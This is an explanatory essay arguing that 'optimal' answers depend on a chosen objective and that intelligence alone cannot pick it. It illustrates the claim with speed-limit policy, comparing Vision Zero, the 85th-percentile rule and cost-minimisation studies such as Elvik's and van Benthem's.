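# Whether the best answer to a practical problem depends on an unstated criterion, and whether greater intelligence can settle disputes about it

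## What does it mean to call an answer optimal?

Someone who asks for the best speed limit for a road usually doesn't say how to judge which limit is best. A traffic engineer can estimate how many people will die on the road each year at 80, 100 or 120 kilometres per hour, and how many hours drivers will spend on it. These estimates aren't enough to settle the choice, because a family living beside the road and a haulage firm using it could accept every figure and still want different limits.

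Calling a tax rate or a medical treatment the best raises the question of what measure it is best by, and this question comes up in several fields. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, starts from some measure of how good each outcome is. Economists and planners need such a measure before they can compare projects, and moral philosophers ask whether any one measure is the right one. The question also leads to an argument about the limits of intelligence. If an answer is best only relative to an aim, a more intelligent adviser can find better ways to reach that aim, but can't determine which aim to have by intelligence alone.

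### One set of facts, several optima

An *option* is something the decision maker could choose, here a speed limit. A *criterion* is something people use to judge options, such as deaths per year or hours of travel. An *objective function* is a rule that ranks the options by giving each one a number. If the rule combines several criteria, the *weight* of a criterion is how much it counts relative to the others. An option is *optimal* (or an optimum) if it is at least as good as every other available option under a stated objective function.

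*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the standard mathematical form of an optimization problem. It consists of a decision x, a function f that assigns a single number to each possible x, and constraints that rule out some values of x. The optimum is the permitted x with the highest f(x). Somebody has to write down f and the constraints before the calculation can start.

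The figures below are invented. They are based on 400 million kilometres of driving a year, with one person in each car and everyone travelling at the speed limit. Lower is better in every column.

| Speed limit | Deaths per year | Hours of travel per year | Total hours if a death counts as 300,000 hours | Total hours if a death counts as 600,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 4 | 5.0 million | 6.2 million | 7.4 million |
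| 100 km/h | 6 | 4.0 million | 5.8 million | 7.6 million |
| 120 km/h | 10 | 3.3 million | 6.3 million | 9.3 million |

The optimum is 80 if only deaths matter and 120 if only hours matter. If each death counts as much as 300,000 hours of travel, the optimum is 100, but at 600,000 hours it is 80 again. The switch happens at 500,000 hours, because moving from 80 to 100 saves a million hours and adds two deaths. Two people could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still choose different rows.

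If the only objective were to minimize deaths, a speed limit of zero would be better than any limit in the table. Laufer and colleagues make the same point about carmakers who advertise the safest car, arguing that if safety were the only objective, the car would stay parked.

A value can also serve as a constraint. Minimising hours while allowing no more than six deaths a year gives 100, and allowing no more than five gives 80. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to run its transport. Private firms could maximise profit while meeting a minimum level of service to poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money, but they can leave the same neighbourhoods with very different service.

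Some comparisons need no weights. Suppose a badly signed version of the 80 limit led to five deaths and 5.2 million hours. Anyone who cares about deaths and hours, in whatever proportion, would prefer the ordinary 80. The three limits in the table, however, lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that nobody can improve on one criterion without loss on another. Economists often draw the frontier with different people's welfare as the criteria, and Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, point out that it then contains many points. Choosing among them means deciding what is fair, which was the original question.

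### The argument in four steps

The argument about intelligence has no single owner, and parts of it turn up in planning, economics and computer science. It runs:

1. "Optimal" is a relation between an option and an objective.
2. Practical questions often leave the objective unstated.
3. Given an objective, greater intelligence improves beliefs, inference and the supply of options.
4. So greater intelligence alone does not settle which objective to use.

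Premise 1 is close to a definition, but people often ignore it. Laufer and colleagues call it a category error to describe something as optimal, such as "an optimal economic policy", when neither the decision nor the goal is determinate. They add that replacing "maximise" with "minimise" turns the worst strategy into the optimum, and that any decision is optimal given a suitable objective and a short enough list of options. Kloumann and Tygert give an extreme example, a function that scores 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else. Whatever happens is optimal under that function, so nobody could use it to choose anything.

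A person who believes in moral facts can accept Premise 1 and still hold that one objective is the correct one, because the premise does not imply that all objectives are equally good. Premise 1 is harder to defend if the criteria cannot be put on one scale, because then there may be no objective function for "optimal" to refer to.

Premise 2 rightly includes the word "often", because context frequently supplies the criterion a speaker left out. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites city plumbing, where engineers can readily design near-optimal systems, and says that largely factual problems should have such solutions once people agree on a loss function (an objective function in which lower is better). An unstated objective may therefore still exist, in the asker's head or in the common wants of the people affected. The main test of this premise is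 whether the missing criterion can be found in what people want. Another test is how much of an apparent dispute about objectives is really about facts, since people who argue over a speed limit may only disagree about how many crashes it will cause.

Premise 3 fits the way computer scientists have usually defined intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the definition that prevailed in the field's early decades, under which a machine is more intelligent the better its actions are likely to serve its objectives. People set those objectives, and the machine works out how to achieve them.

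In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) ask where intelligence matters in a decision problem. They exclude raw calculation, since an abacus can calculate too. Noticing all the available options might be part of intelligence, but they mostly locate it in forming a realistic view of what the world might be like, one that neither rules out real possibilities nor discards credible information. They write that "decision theory does not question preferences," and they treat the welfare function (their name for the objective function) as something the decision maker has already chosen out of personal preference.

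On the invented road, intelligence of this kind could help a great deal. Suppose a better crash model shows that the 120 limit would cause seven deaths instead of ten. If a death counts as 300,000 hours, 120 becomes optimal without any change in people's values. Or suppose a cleverer engineer designs a junction that works at speeds up to 100 and cuts deaths at that limit from six to three. Leaving aside construction costs, the new option causes fewer deaths than the old 100 or the old 80 and is no worse than either on hours, so people no longer need to argue about those two. They may still disagree about whether to prefer it to 120.

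Step 4 does not follow from premise 3 alone, because greater intelligence could improve more than beliefs, inference and options. Step 4 also requires that greater intelligence not make a reasoner better at choosing *ends*, the things people want for their own sake. The argument depends mostly on this added premise, which many readers will associate with David Hume. Defining intelligence as success at given goals cannot establish the premise, because that definition leaves out the choice of goals. The test is whether reasoning can choose between ends or only between means. Even if reasoning can guide the choice of ends to some extent, a weaker form of step 4 could still hold, unless unlimited reasoning would bring everyone to the same answer. Evidence on whether better reasoners agree more in practice also bears on that, though less directly.

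Even when the objective is fixed, a decision maker who is unsure of the facts needs a rule for handling the uncertainty. One rule maximises the average result, weighted by probability. Another picks the option whose worst case is least bad. A third minimises the largest amount by which the chosen option could fall short of what would have been best. Specialists have no agreed way to choose among these rules, but Dominitz and Manski say it would be foolhardy to insist that a different form of intelligence could never find one. They are writing about rules for uncertainty, but the same caution seems reasonable for ends, at least where the only evidence is that nobody has yet seen how to settle the matter.

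### What a question can leave out

People who agree on a goal often haven't settled what would count as the best way to reach it. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that there are countless ways to pursue a goal such as global road safety, and that how to weigh the relevant factors is often not a technical question. The paper is responding to the idea that AI could achieve such goals without much political negotiation because hardly anyone objects to them.

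A question can leave out which effects count. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The company's calculation is correct, but it doesn't include working conditions. Governments openly choose which effects to count. The US Department of Transportation's guidance for grant applicants still provided for carbon dioxide emissions in the comparison of a project's benefits and costs in 2024 (USDOT, 2024). The department has since removed the money values for carbon dioxide and no longer recommends counting it in money terms (USDOT, *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, 2026). A rail line that takes lorries off the road can therefore lose part of its estimated benefit even though its emissions are unchanged.

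A question can also leave out whose interests count. A board of directors with no union member may pay out the company's earnings as dividends, while a board with one might raise wages. Even a calculation that includes everybody may not show who gains and who loses. *EPA's Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that a policy passes a benefit-cost test if its total benefits exceed its total costs. The winners could then in principle compensate the losers, but the test does not require them to, and the agency says that policymakers will typically need other information about how the gains and losses are distributed.

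Calling an answer optimal also requires deciding how much each effect counts, which governments commonly do by converting effects into money. The *value of a statistical life* is the total amount people would pay for risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $60 to remove it. On average, the risk kills one of them, so together they would pay 100,000 × $60, or $6 million, to prevent one expected death. The EPA does the same calculation with $100 per person and gets $10 million. It stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death.

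The *value of time* is the money a traveller would pay to save an hour of travel. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets it as a percentage of hourly income, and the percentage depends on the type of trip.

In its 2026 material, USDOT uses $13.7 million for each death prevented and $21.80 for each hour saved, which gives preventing one death the same weight as saving about 628,000 hours of travel, or some 72 years. In its worked example, a project separates a road from a railway where seven people have died in ten years. USDOT values preventing such deaths at $9.59 million a year and sparing 1,000 cars a day a two-minute wait at $403,155.

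On the invented road, the department's weight makes 80 the optimal limit. If the value of time stays the same but each death is valued at $6 million, the weight drops to about 275,000 hours and the optimal limit becomes 100. These dollar values are estimates of what people will pay, not facts about the road, and they change over time. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025. The increase reflects changes in prices and real incomes.

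Effects in the distant future also need a weight, which the discount rate provides. In 2024, USDOT told applicants to discount most benefits and costs by 3.1 per cent a year. The rate is now 7 per cent. A dollar of benefit thirty years away counted for about 40 cents at the old rate and about 13 cents at the new one. The change matters a good deal for a bridge but hardly at all for traffic lights.

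### Incomplete questions and questions with no answer

Asking for the best speed limit is like asking "How long is the drive?" without naming a destination: the question is incomplete. Once someone specifies which effects and which people to count, and how much weight to give each, the answer can be calculated. Saying that the question has *no* answer makes the further claim that no choice of weights is correct, however much anyone knows.

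The two claims are easy to confuse. Rittel and Webber (1973) make both within a few lines of *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*. They say that nobody can sensibly call the solution to a social problem optimal "unless severe qualifications are imposed first", which is a claim about incompleteness. "Even worse", they continue, there are no solutions in the sense of definitive and objective answers. A planner could accept the first claim, write down the qualifications and proceed, but the second would mean that those qualifications were only one of several defensible choices.

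*The Specification Trap* (2025) describes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, people have not discovered the right weights for these values because none exist.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, take three accounts of such unclarity from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Consider a dispute over whether one road is better than another. On the first account, a true ranking exists but the disputants do not know it. On the second, the relation between the values is itself fuzzy, so there is no sharp ranking to know. On the third, the values at stake are incomparable. The difference matters for step 4 of the argument about intelligence. If a true ranking exists, a sufficiently able reasoner might find it, and intelligence could then supply the missing objective. If the values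 are incomparable, no amount of intelligence will find a ranking. Premises 1 and 2 are compatible with either possibility.

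## How does the best speed limit change with the criterion?

Swedish legislators, American traffic engineers and transport economists judge speed limits by different criteria. Sweden's policy starts from the forces that a human body can survive. American engineers have usually started from the speeds that drivers already choose. Economists look for the speed that minimizes the total cost of travel. The resulting limits can be close on a motorway, but they may differ by 30 km/h on a residential street.

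### What a body can survive

Since minimising accidents alone would mean stopping the traffic, people who put safety first need a criterion that still lets cars move.

The best-known criterion is Vision Zero, which the Swedish parliament adopted by a large majority in October 1997. Its goal is that eventually nobody will die or be seriously injured in road traffic. In *Vision Zero*, Tingvall and Haworth (1999) assume that drivers will keep making mistakes and that some crashes will always happen. They want to rule out foreseeable crashes violent enough to cause death or long-term harm. The goal mostly excludes dented cars and injuries that heal. They say a safe junction might have more accidents than a less safe one, provided none of them is severe. An engineer who counts accidents and an engineer who follows Vision Zero could therefore rank the same two junctions in opposite orders.

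The speeds follow from the kinds of collision a road makes possible:

| What could happen on the road | Highest travel speed under Vision Zero |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| A car hits another car from the side | 50 km/h |
| Two cars meet head-on | 70 km/h |
| None of these | 100 km/h or more |

These figures assume well-designed cars and that everyone wears a seat belt. If a town wants traffic to go faster than 30 on a street where people cross, it has to separate the people from the cars, for instance with a bridge or a tunnel. In optimization terms, survival is a constraint. Planners may raise the limit until a likely crash would exceed what the body can take, and no saving of time justifies going higher. Tingvall and Haworth quote an ethical rule that life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". Spending still matters, because where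 a government won't pay for barriers and bridges, the limit has to come down.

Someone also has to decide how small a risk of death counts as survivable. Elvik (2017), in *Miniscenario*, a report for the Norwegian road authority, averages five studies of pedestrians hit by cars. The chance of death is about 2 per cent at an impact speed of 30 km/h, 5.5 per cent at 40 and 14 per cent at 50. SafetyNet's *Speeding* (2009), a review co-financed by the European Commission, reproduces much higher figures from Ashton and Mackay's 1979 results, which put the chance at 45 per cent at 48 km/h. Based on the newer figures, Elvik treats a limit of 40 as compatible with Vision Zero, partly because drivers often brake before they hit anyone. Kröyer, Jonsson and Várhelyi object that a pedestrian hit at 40 is more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 30. The two sides use similar risk curves but disagree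 about how close to zero the risk must be.

In practice, even Swedish officials weigh time against safety. *Reduced default speed limits in built-up areas in Sweden*, by the government's transport analysis agency, Trafikanalys, compares default limits of 40 and 30 km/h. It counts shorter delays in favour of 40, and greater safety and more walking and cycling in favour of 30. This is sensible policy analysis, but the ethical rule forbids that kind of exchange.

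Few existing limits pass the survival test. Adelaide University's *Safety not enough of a factor in setting speed limits* (2026), which analysed eight years of crashes in two Australian states, reports that the risk of death in a crash was not negligible at any limit. A crash in an 80 km/h zone was three times as likely to be fatal as one in a 50 km/h zone, and a crash in a 100 km/h zone was more than six times as likely. Besides lower limits, the researchers mention better roads and better cars as remedies, since either would raise the speed that the same criterion allows. British road safety specialists reason similarly in the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), which defines safe speeds for different roads from the facts that people make mistakes and are easily injured.

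### What drivers choose

The *85th-percentile rule* sets a limit near the speed that 85 per cent of drivers stay at or below when other traffic isn't holding them up. Engineers time the cars at one spot. If 85 out of 100 are doing 97 km/h or less, the engineers start with 97 and adjust it for the crash record, the layout of the road and the buildings beside it.

The National Academies' *Managing Speeds*, an American review from 1998, traces the 85th-percentile rule to a 1941 committee that suggested using the speed below which 80 or 90 per cent of drivers travel. By 1960 most state highway departments relied mainly on the 85th percentile, and in a 1997 survey it was still the most widely used factor in setting limits for particular stretches of road. According to a review from Minnesota's Local Road Research Board (LRRB), Greece also starts from the 85th percentile, but Norway and Sweden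 set limits to minimise injuries, and many American states post limits well below the 85th percentile.

Engineers have given several reasons for the rule, and they don't all appeal to the same criterion. They have argued that most drivers can judge a safe speed, that the police can concentrate on the fastest 15 per cent, and that traffic moving at similar speeds has fewer conflicts. Studies from the 1960s also found that, on certain roads, cars travelling between about the average speed and the 85th percentile had the fewest crashes. SafetyNet reports that later Australian and British studies confirmed the higher risk for fast drivers but found no evidence of a higher risk for slow ones, which weakens the safety case for the rule.

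Engineers can use the 85th-percentile rule without writing down an objective function, but it is possible to construct one that fits. Suppose the aim is to keep the limit close to the speed each driver prefers. Each km/h by which the limit is too low for a driver counts as 85 points of dissatisfaction, and each km/h by which it is too high counts as 15. At the 85th percentile, raising the limit by 1 km/h helps the faster 15 per cent of drivers and bothers the slower 85 per cent. The gain (15 × 85) equals the loss (85 × 15), so no other limit does better. If both kinds of error counted equally, the best limit would be the median driver's preferred speed. On this measure, choosing the 85th percentile treats a limit that is too low for a driver as between five and six times as bad as one that is too high by the same amount. The engineers who adopted the rule didn't argue for it in this way,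 and several of their reasons had nothing to do with satisfying drivers.

If the best speed limit is defined by how fast people drive, it changes when their speeds change. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit on some rural motorways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. According to the National Academies, the 85th-percentile speed rose by about 5 km/h between 1986 and 1988 in states that raised the limit, and by nearly 3 km/h in states that kept it at 55. An engineer who re-applied the rule in a state that kept the 55 limit would have found a higher "best" limit, even though nothing else about the road had changed.

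Asking drivers their opinion gives a different measure from watching them drive. In a Dutch survey that Elvik describes, people saw photographs of 27 roads, all with a limit of 80 km/h, but were not told the limit. About 39 per cent of the answers were 80 km/h and 32 per cent were 100 km/h. So even if drivers' preferences are the right criterion, somebody has to choose how to combine them.

The rule also leaves out people who aren't driving. The National Academies consider it less suitable for residential streets, where pedestrian safety and access to houses matter more than flow. From 1987, the Australian state of Victoria addressed this by having experts review more than 60 sites and building their judgments into a computer program. An official answers questions about a road, and the program recommends a limit. Its recommendations are usually close to the 85th percentile on fast roads and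 tend to be lower on busy urban streets. The program made the rules explicit, but its recommendations still depend on what the experts thought mattered. There is a separate dispute about whether drivers' choices deserve any authority. Elvik (2010), in *A restatement of the case for speed limits*, says they have none unless they are objectively rational.

### The lowest total cost

In 1974 the United States lowered its maximum highway speed limit to 55 miles per hour, about 89 km/h, to save fuel. Crouch (1976), in *A Framework for the Analysis of Optimal Maximum Highway Speed Limits*, pointed out that a speed limit affects more than fuel use, so 55 would be best for society only by luck. He proposed adding up the costs of travel time, accidents, running vehicles and enforcing the limit. Some of these costs fall as speed rises and others grow, so he expected the total to form a U-shaped curve,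 with the optimal limit at the lowest point. The paper set out the method without any data.

The idea predates Crouch. In 1962 the American engineer Oppenlander proposed minimising the combined cost of vehicle operation, time, crashes and discomfort. In the same year Marcellis calculated an optimum of 80 km/h for cars in rural areas. In towns the optimum fell from 66 to 47 km/h as stops per mile increased. The National Academies noted in 1998 that nobody had used such limits, and Elvik (2018), in *How can the notion of optimal speed limits best be applied*, knew of no place that had adopted them since.

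Governments have continued to change speed limits for one reason at a time. *Road speed limit matters* (Alcaraz Carrillo de Albornoz, Molina Millán and colleagues, 2021) lists several cases. Spain cut its motorway limit from 120 to 110 km/h in 2011 to save fuel, Madrid lowers the limit on its ring road from 90 to 70 when pollution is high, and France cut the limit on secondary roads from 90 to 80 in 2018 to reduce accidents.

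A stripped-down model shows how the calculation works. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that time and accidents are the only costs and that every car travels at v km/h. A kilometre takes 1/v hours, so if an hour is worth T dollars, the time cost is T/v per kilometre. Let a be the accident cost per kilometre at 80 km/h, and let that cost grow with the fourth power of speed. The total cost per kilometre is

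C(v) = T/v + a(v/80)⁴

The fourth power comes from the Swedish researcher Nilsson. According to SafetyNet, Nilsson began with the physics of kinetic energy, which suggested that injury accidents grow with the square of speed. Data from Swedish roads where the limit had changed then led him to raise the power to three for accidents with severe injuries and four for fatal ones. Under this rule, a 1 per cent increase in speed means roughly 4 per cent more fatal accidents. On the invented road described earlier, deaths rose from four to six between 80 and 100 km/h, whereas Nilsson's rule would have raised them to nearly ten. Using the fourth power for all accident costs somewhat exaggerates how fast they rise, because lesser injuries increase more slowly with speed.

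At the bottom of the curve the slope is zero:

−T/v² + 4av³/80⁴ = 0, which gives v⁵ = T·80⁴/(4a)

Driving 1 per cent faster cuts the time cost by 1 per cent and raises the accident cost by 4 per cent. The speed is best when the time cost is four times the accident cost, because the two changes then cancel.

| Value of an hour (T) | Accident cost per km at 80 km/h (a) | Optimal speed |
|---|---|---|
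| $20 | $0.05 | about 84 km/h |
| $20 | $0.10 | about 73 km/h |
| $40 | $0.05 | about 96 km/h |
| $40 | $0.10 | about 84 km/h |

Doubling both weights brings the optimum back to 84 km/h, since only their ratio matters. Because the formula contains a fifth root, doubling one weight moves the optimum by only 13 to 15 per cent. The accident weight would have to be about 170 times as high to bring this road's optimum down to 30 km/h. A street full of pedestrians would start from a higher accident cost, so the multiple there would be smaller. Still, reading Vision Zero as cost minimisation with a rather high price on life would be a mistake.

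Published estimates, several of which Elvik reviews, change with the weights as the formula predicts. For residential streets in Australia, Cameron found an optimum of 55 or 50 km/h, depending on which of two standard methods was used to put a money value on injuries. A study of an Iranian motorway with a limit of 110 km/h found an optimum of 73 km/h, which it attributed largely to low incomes, because they make an hour of travel worth less money. In 1983 Kamerud found that the American limit of 55 miles per hour made very little difference to total costs, but the calculation valued a death at only about $12,000 and included nothing for the value of life itself. Even at $200,000 per death, the benefits of the limit would have exceeded its costs.

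### Whose costs?

Anyone adding up all the costs must still decide whose costs to include. In 2002 Rune Elvik, of the Institute of Transport Economics in Oslo, estimated optimal speed limits for Norway and Sweden from four perspectives. The societal perspective included travel time, vehicle costs, accidents, noise and air pollution. The road-user perspective left out effects on other people, chiefly the environmental ones. The taxpayer perspective left out costs that motorists had arguably already paid through vehicle taxes. The residential perspective was that of people living along the road.

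The road-user and taxpayer perspectives generally gave the highest limits, and the residential perspective gave the lowest. Better accident data wouldn't remove these differences, because the perspectives count different effects. The residential perspective includes noise, for instance, while the road-user perspective does not.

The societal perspective, which is the one economists normally use, produced these limits for some common kinds of road:

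| Type of road | Limit at the time | Optimal limit, Norway | Optimal limit, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 90 in Norway, 110 in Sweden | 100 | 110 |
| Rural highway | 80 in Norway, 90 in Sweden | 70 | 80 |
| Main urban road | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Residential street | 30 | 40 | 60 |

Set beside the Vision Zero speeds, these figures show where the choice of criterion has most effect. A rural road where cars can meet head-on gets 70 under Vision Zero, the same as the Norwegian cost-minimising limit and 10 below the Swedish one. Motorways come out at 100 or more by either method. On residential streets Vision Zero gives 30, whereas minimising total cost gave 40 in Norway and 60 in Sweden. (Elvik's later estimates for Norway are mostly higher, largely because the roads have become safer and the official value of time has risen.)

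### The flat bottom of the curve

Elvik's 2002 study also found that on some roads, particularly motorways, total cost hardly changed between 70 and 110 km/h. He compared picking the optimal limit from that range to tossing a coin. His 2017 report has a similar result for Norwegian roads with a limit of 80 km/h, where total cost varies by less than 15 per cent between 60 and 100 km/h. Raising or lowering the cost of accidents by 20 per cent leaves the optimal limit at 80 km/h.

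The illustrative formula behaves in the same way. With an hour worth $20 and an accident cost of 5 cents per kilometre at 80 km/h, the costs per kilometre are:

| Speed | Time | Accidents | Total | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 33.3 cents | 1.6 cents | 34.9 cents | 17% |
| 70 km/h | 28.6 cents | 2.9 cents | 31.5 cents | 5% |
| 84 km/h | 23.8 cents | 6.1 cents | 29.9 cents | – |
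| 100 km/h | 20.0 cents | 12.2 cents | 32.2 cents | 8% |
| 110 km/h | 18.2 cents | 17.9 cents | 36.1 cents | 21% |

Any smooth curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. Here, a speed 10 per cent above or below the optimum adds about 2 per cent to the total, and a speed 20 per cent away adds about 8 per cent. Beyond that, the total rises quickly.

Because the total cost is so flat near its minimum, someone who cares only about the total loses little if the limit is somewhat different from the one they prefer. Suppose one planner gives accidents the weight in the table and wants 84 km/h, while another gives them twice that weight and wants 73. If the limit is set at 84, the road costs about 4.5 per cent more than it would at 73, by the second planner's weights. Many people would accept a loss of that size to end an argument. But a small percentage can still be a lot of money. Choosing 70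 instead of 84 costs an extra 1.6 cents per kilometre, or about $6.5 million a year on a road that carries 400 million vehicle-kilometres of traffic a year.

For the people who might die on the road, the difference between the planners is large. Under Nilsson's rule, traffic at 84 causes about 74 per cent more deaths than traffic at 73. The totals at 70 and 100 are 31.5 and 32.2 cents, only about 2 per cent apart, but accidents cost four times as much at 100. If ten people a year would die at 70, about 42 would die at 100, while every driver on a 10-kilometre trip would arrive about two and a half minutes sooner. The totals are close because many small savings of time offset a few very large losses, and the drivers who save time are mostly not the people who die. SafetyNet adds that drivers notice the advantages of speed on each trip but hardly ever experience the harm, because the risk on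 any one trip is so small.

When two speed limits have nearly the same total cost, another criterion can decide between them. Elvik calculates that on Norwegian roads where nothing separates the two directions of traffic, a limit of 70 km/h, the Vision Zero speed, would cost society only slightly more than 80. He sees no strong economic argument against it. A person who minimises total cost and a person who refuses to trade lives for time could both accept 70 there, for different reasons. A haulier who pays for the extra hours might still object, and pointing out that the total barely changes would not answer that objection.

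The same compromise is harder to reach in towns, because the curve isn't flat at low speeds. Slowing from 100 to 90 km/h adds 4 seconds to each kilometre, but slowing from 40 to 30 adds 30 seconds. When only motorists' trips count, travel time dominates the total, and the calculated optimum is 60 km/h even on streets with a limit of 30. In his conference slides *Speed limit policy* (2020), Elvik says this result "cannot be right" and attributes it to the analysis leaving out pedestrians and cyclists, whom fast traffic discourages.

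His 2018 paper applies the wider calculation to a numerical example. A town lowers the limit on one kilometre of street from 50 to 30 km/h, and average speed falls from 49.5 to 41.3 km/h. The street carries 9,500 cars, 900 pedestrians and 1,050 cyclists a day. Over ten years the drivers lose about 31 million kroner, mainly in time. The pedestrians gain 33 million and the cyclists 20 million, because the street becomes more pleasant and feels safer, and better health from the extra walking and cycling adds another 27.5 million. These gains total about 80 million kroner, far more than the drivers lose.

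With 200 pedestrians and 250 cyclists, and with people less ready to change how they travel, drivers still lose about 31 million kroner but everyone else's gains fall to about 7 million, so the lower limit fails the test. The difference between the two versions is partly factual, because it depends on how many people would walk or cycle if traffic were slower. But even when the total is favourable, the drivers are not compensated for their loss.

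## How much of the dispute over speed limits is about facts?

People who disagree about a speed limit may expect different effects, such as different numbers of deaths. They may agree about the effects but weigh them differently. They may also disagree about which effects and which people to count. Most real disputes mix all of these. One way to separate them is to imagine that both sides accept the same figures and ask what they would still argue about.

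### Was the 55 mph limit worth it?

Economists disagreed about the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour that the United States adopted in 1974. Castle (1976) and Lave (1979) found that its costs exceeded its benefits, while Clotfelter and Hahn (1978) found the reverse. In *The Optimum Speed Limit*, Jondrow, Bowes and Levy (1983) note that Clotfelter and Hahn took a different approach and recognised two costs that drivers tend to ignore. Fast drivers put other people at risk, and while the government controlled petrol prices, drivers didn't pay the full social cost of their fuel. Counting those costs is a choice about what to include. Jondrow and colleagues don't say how much of the disagreement this choice explains, so different estimates of the lives saved may also have played a part.

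Those estimates did differ. Road deaths fell from 55,511 in 1973 to 46,402 in 1974, but a fuel shortage had also reduced driving. In *Speed Kills*, Meier and Morgan (1981) attributed the fall overwhelmingly to the new limit. The Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984), a report to Congress by a committee of 19 specialists, credited the limit with 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 9,100 fewer deaths. This dispute is about facts, but it may never be settled because, as the committee pointed out, nobody can now reconstruct the missing data on speeds and deaths from the early to mid-1970s.

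People also disagreed about the facts of why speed is dangerous. *Deja vu all over again*, an article in the University of California transport magazine ACCESS, argues that a higher limit lets law-abiding drivers speed up, which narrows the differences in speed between cars and so makes the road safer. If that effect were large enough, a higher limit could save both time and lives, and nobody would need to weigh one against the other.

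The committee estimated that by 1983 the limit was each year saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives and adding about a billion hours to travel time. That is about 350,000 hours to prevent one death and one serious injury. The Heritage Foundation's *The High Cost of the 55 MPH Speed Limit* valued the same billion hours at $3.65 each and called the limit "a very bad bargain" because the lost time was worth more than ten times the fuel saved, a comparison that leaves out the lives. At $3.65 an hour, 350,000 hours are worth about $1.3 million, so anyone who would pay more than that to prevent a death and a serious injury could call the limit a good bargain on the same figures.

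Some opponents of the limit were open about how they weighed time against lives. *Cost-benefit analysis of the 55-mph speed limit*, a University of Colorado study, used data for 1952 to 1979 to estimate how many lives the limit saved. It concluded that the limit wasn't worth its cost unless travelers' time was worth much less than the best research suggested. *Deep-Six 55* (1985), an article against the limit in the magazine Reason, conceded that people would hardly want engineers or economists to decide the values of time and life for them.

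Jondrow and colleagues found that the best speed limit ranged from about 25 to 114 miles per hour as they varied the value of an hour from $5 to $20 and the value of a life from $100,000 to $10 million. They narrowed the range by assuming that drivers on a road without a limit choose sensibly between time and risk. If such drivers choose 85 miles per hour, roughly the speed on German motorways, the best limit falls between 74 and 79 once the harm to others is included. But this method lets drivers decide how much time is worth relative to safety, and someone who thinks drivers are too careless with their own lives would reject it.

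The committee tried a comparison without money. It noted that 350,000 hours is about 40 years of driving and that the average person killed on the road loses about 41 years of life, and it thought many people would accept that exchange. A later study, *65 mph winners and losers final grant report*, used a similar method and concluded that a 65 mph limit loses at least as much time as it saves. Counting in years avoids putting a price on life, but it still weights the two by treating a year in a car as equal to a year of life.

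The committee could not agree about rural interstates, which are among the safest American roads. It estimated that a higher limit there would save about 850,000 hours, or nearly 100 years, for every life lost. Some of the remaining disagreement was about facts, such as whether drivers who got used to 65 mph on these roads would also speed up elsewhere. The committee left the choice to elected officials.

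States have since chosen different limits. Albalate, an economist in Barcelona, interprets the American debate as a difference in how people value mobility and safety, and notes that states with a greater need for driving tend to have higher limits, even where death rates are among the highest. But this pattern could arise even if people in every state valued an hour and a life the same, because those in a large, thinly populated state may gain more hours from a higher limit.

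### What happened when limits rose

The 65 mph limits that Congress allowed in 1987 applied to rural interstates but not to other rural highways. Whether a road counted as an interstate often depended on when it was built or on defence planning, so fairly similar roads in the same state had different limits. *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) uses these differences to measure the effects of the higher limits in California, Oregon and Washington. It also studies the increases of 1996, after Congress abolished the national limit.

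Van Benthem compared the change on roads whose limit rose with the change over the same period on similar roads whose limit stayed the same. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the changes is the effect of the limit. For pollution and births, he compared places near the affected roads with places further away.

Raising the limit by 10 miles per hour made traffic only 3 to 4 miles per hour faster, but fatal accidents rose by 34 to 60 per cent and accidents of all kinds by 9 to 15 per cent. Near the affected roads, carbon monoxide rose by 14 to 24 per cent, and the rate of fetal deaths in the last third of pregnancy rose by about 9 per cent. In the main calculation for 1987, drivers and passengers gained time worth $156 million a year, against costs of $345 million, or about $546 million if pollution's effects on adult health are included.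 Across the different assumptions used, the costs were two to seven times the benefits.

He also calculated the value of a statistical life at which the higher speed would break even. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a higher limit saves time worth $100 million a year and causes 20 more deaths. If those are the only effects, the benefits exceed the costs as long as preventing a death is valued at less than $5 million. If the higher limit also causes $60 million of injuries, fuel use and pollution, the remaining benefit is $40 million, and the break-even value falls to $2 million.

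Drivers receive the whole $100 million in saved time, but suppose they bear only $28 million of the other costs and 12 of the 20 deaths, while other people bear the rest. Driving faster is then worthwhile for drivers if they value a life at up to $6 million ($72 million ÷ 12). They can put the same value on a life as everyone else and still choose a higher speed than would be best for society.

Van Benthem's results follow this pattern:

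| Costs included | Value of a statistical life below which going faster pays |
|---|---|
| The driver's own costs | $6.0 million |
| Society's costs, from fatal accidents only | $5.1 million |
| Society's costs, also including injuries, fuel, climate damage and harm to babies before and after birth | $2.0 million |
| The same, plus pollution's effects on adult health | $0.9 million |

A person who values a life at $4 million could therefore drive faster when the limit rises and still vote against raising it.

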